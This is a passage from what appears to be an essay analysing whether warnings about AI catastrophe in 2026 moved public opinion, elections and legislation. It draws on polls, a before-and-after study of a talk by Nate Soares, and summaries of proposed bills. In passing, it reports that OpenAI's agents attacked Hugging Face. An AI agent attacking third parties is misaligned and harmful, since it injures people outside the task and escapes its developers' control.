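Ball makes the related complaint that stories of doom shift responsibility from companies to machines. The 97 people who read about catastrophe held users and developers about as responsible for harm afterwards as before, which is weak evidence against that claim. But most of the harms they judged were much more mundane than the attack on Hugging Face, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours.

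Live argument can also change people's views. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spent about an hour at Harvard University in March 2026 discussing the book and answering questions and counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly permanent, if nobody restrains the companies, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median answer moved up by only one.

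| Had heard the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views shifted most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts came from just two people. The study has no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares, a committed pessimist about AI, was helping to measure the effect of his own talk. People may also feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll. All of these would tend to exaggerate the effect, yet 61% of the audience gave the same answer after the hour-long talk as before it.

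Other experiments vary the slant of a story. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes, describes a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues in which presenting AI as progress raised support for AI-related policies, while presenting it as a risk lowered support. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), readers rated positive and negative articles about factory robots very differently (a Pillai's trace of 0.38, where zero would mean no difference). But they were rating the articles, so these ratings don't show whether the articles changed their views of robots.

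The studies by Hoes and Gilardi and by Hou and colleagues used only written text, so we can't tell from them how much a picture of the Terminator adds to a story's effect, or how a lifetime of watching films affects people.

### Did the warnings of September 2026 move opinion?

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. If such widely followed coverage changes minds quickly, polls taken before and after it should show different opinions.

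| Poll | Answer | Results in order |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026, before the warnings) |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 36% (late 2024) |

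*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* treats the three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll as news. The "new high" is the highest figure since March, when the pollsters first asked the question. It may also be chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's had about the same number, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.375 × 0.625 × 2/1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points,

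where 0.375 is the average of the two results. Three divided by 1.9 gives a *z* of about 1.6, short of the 1.96 that statisticians usually require. If opinion had not changed at all, two such polls would still differ by this much about one time in eight.

By the same arithmetic, the true change could have been anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly seven, so the result doesn't prove that nothing happened. If the rise was real and occurred only among the 69% who had followed the news, it was a little over four points in that group. An effect of that size would be modest but worth knowing about, and two polls this small would often miss it.

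Quinnipiac's polls suggest the opposite. The share of people expecting more harm than good from AI was two points lower in September than in March, which Quinnipiac called little changed. The share had risen from 44% to 55% in the year before March, an increase far too large to be chance in samples of this kind. That rise came before the public had heard of Coxon and before OpenAI's agents had attacked anyone.

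Worry about jobs is a more likely explanation for that earlier rise. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same year. People also became more familiar with AI, as the share using it to research things they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%. Either change could have soured opinion, as could news about something else, but the polls show only that these changes happened over the same period.

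Other pollsters found the same timing. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen back to 39%, after falling to 31% the year before. The Pew Research Center found that young adults' concern was still rising in a survey that ended on 28 June, ten days before the first message on the agents' July board.

### Some opinions did move

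Questions about AI's effect on daily life are a poor way to measure the effect of warnings about extinction. Someone might tell Quinnipiac that AI does more good than harm in their daily life and still fear what OpenAI's next agents will do. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is much more relevant.

Worry on that question has fallen as well as risen. YouGov found 46% of Americans very or somewhat concerned in April 2023. By the end of 2024 the figure was 36%, as MarketingProfs reported. That drop is well beyond sampling error, and it came even though AI had improved a great deal. Concern then began to rise again, and YouGov (2025) noted more of it than in March of that year. Gallup's series has a similar dip. Whatever alarm ChatGPT's arrival caused seems to have faded, so September's alarm may fade too if nothing else happens.

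The clearest change in any of the series is the 19-point rise since 2023 in the share of liberals who told YouGov they were worried about AI ending humanity. But the rise spans three years, and some of it probably came before the warnings. Conservatives' worry hardly changed over the same three years of news, which is evidence against the idea that alarming coverage simply makes people afraid. Conservatives may have read different reports, or the warnings may have worried some of them while President Trump's attacks reassured others. Liberals may also have come to distrust technology executives for political reasons, and that distrust could have made them fear AI.

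YouGov's other September reports give the best hint of a quick effect. YouGov headed its American report "concerns are rising quickly", and its British report, published in the week of the warnings, described Britons as increasingly worried. But a rise measured against a poll from months earlier could have begun well before Coxon resigned.

A proper test would compare people who had seen the news with similar people who had missed it. Comparing the 69% with everyone else would not be enough, because people who follow AI news probably already differed from the rest. General worry also had limited room to grow, since 80% of Americans had told Quinnipiac in March that they were concerned about AI.

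### Protests and lawsuits

Fear did not stop people from using AI. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they had never used an AI tool fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026, even as opinion of AI worsened. Someone who fears losing control of superintelligence has no particular reason to give up a chatbot that drafts emails.

A photograph in Portside's *The Entire Journalism Industry Is on a Collision Course With AI* (2026) shows protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on 20 October, holding signs that read "Freeze AI Now". They could have held those signs because they expected extinction, had lost a job to AI or lived beside a data centre. The article discusses none of these concerns. Jason Pramas, who wrote it, runs a journalism non-profit that has joined 59 other publishers in suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using their articles without permission or payment.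 The publishers control more than 500 news outlets, so many newsrooms that report on AI have owners who are suing AI companies.

Opposition to AI data centres has more to do with their local effects than with fear of losing control of AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Among opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so people who objected to what a company might train there could not say so. Still, electricity costs and water use are evidently enough to explain most of the opposition.

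### The midterm elections

In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that AI was newly prominent in the elections and that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The list does not include loss of control, which had led the news less than two months earlier.

This is some of the best evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts politicians, and it suggests that candidates were not distracted during the campaign. They went back to the harms that Lennard and other critics wanted them to discuss. They had good reason to, since complaining about electricity bills wins more votes. Even voters who expected AI to drive humanity extinct rarely named it as one of their top two issues in Jain's poll before the summer.

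Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favour stricter safety rules did well. Those results may reflect what voters thought about AI, but one party won easily that year, so they also depend on how many of its candidates each group backed.

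### The bills before Congress

Legislation has followed the warnings about advanced AI more closely than the campaign did. By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

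Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

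The critics have a stronger case here. Voters heard about jobs and utility bills, but the major proposals deal mainly with dangerous models. Still, a law written for future dangers can help with present ones. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is what a company in Hugging Face's position would need. Congress can also pass more than one law, so a bill about dangerous models does not prove that Congress has neglected deepfakes.

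It is hard to say how much the coverage influenced these bills. Legislators were reacting to the attack on Hugging Face as well as to headlines about Coxon, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill on loss of control in 2025, before the attack or the headlines. The election probably matters more to what happens next. In Transformer's view, the election made strong AI legislation much more likely, but none of the three proposals is law, and the president, who would need to sign any of them, calls the danger a hoax.
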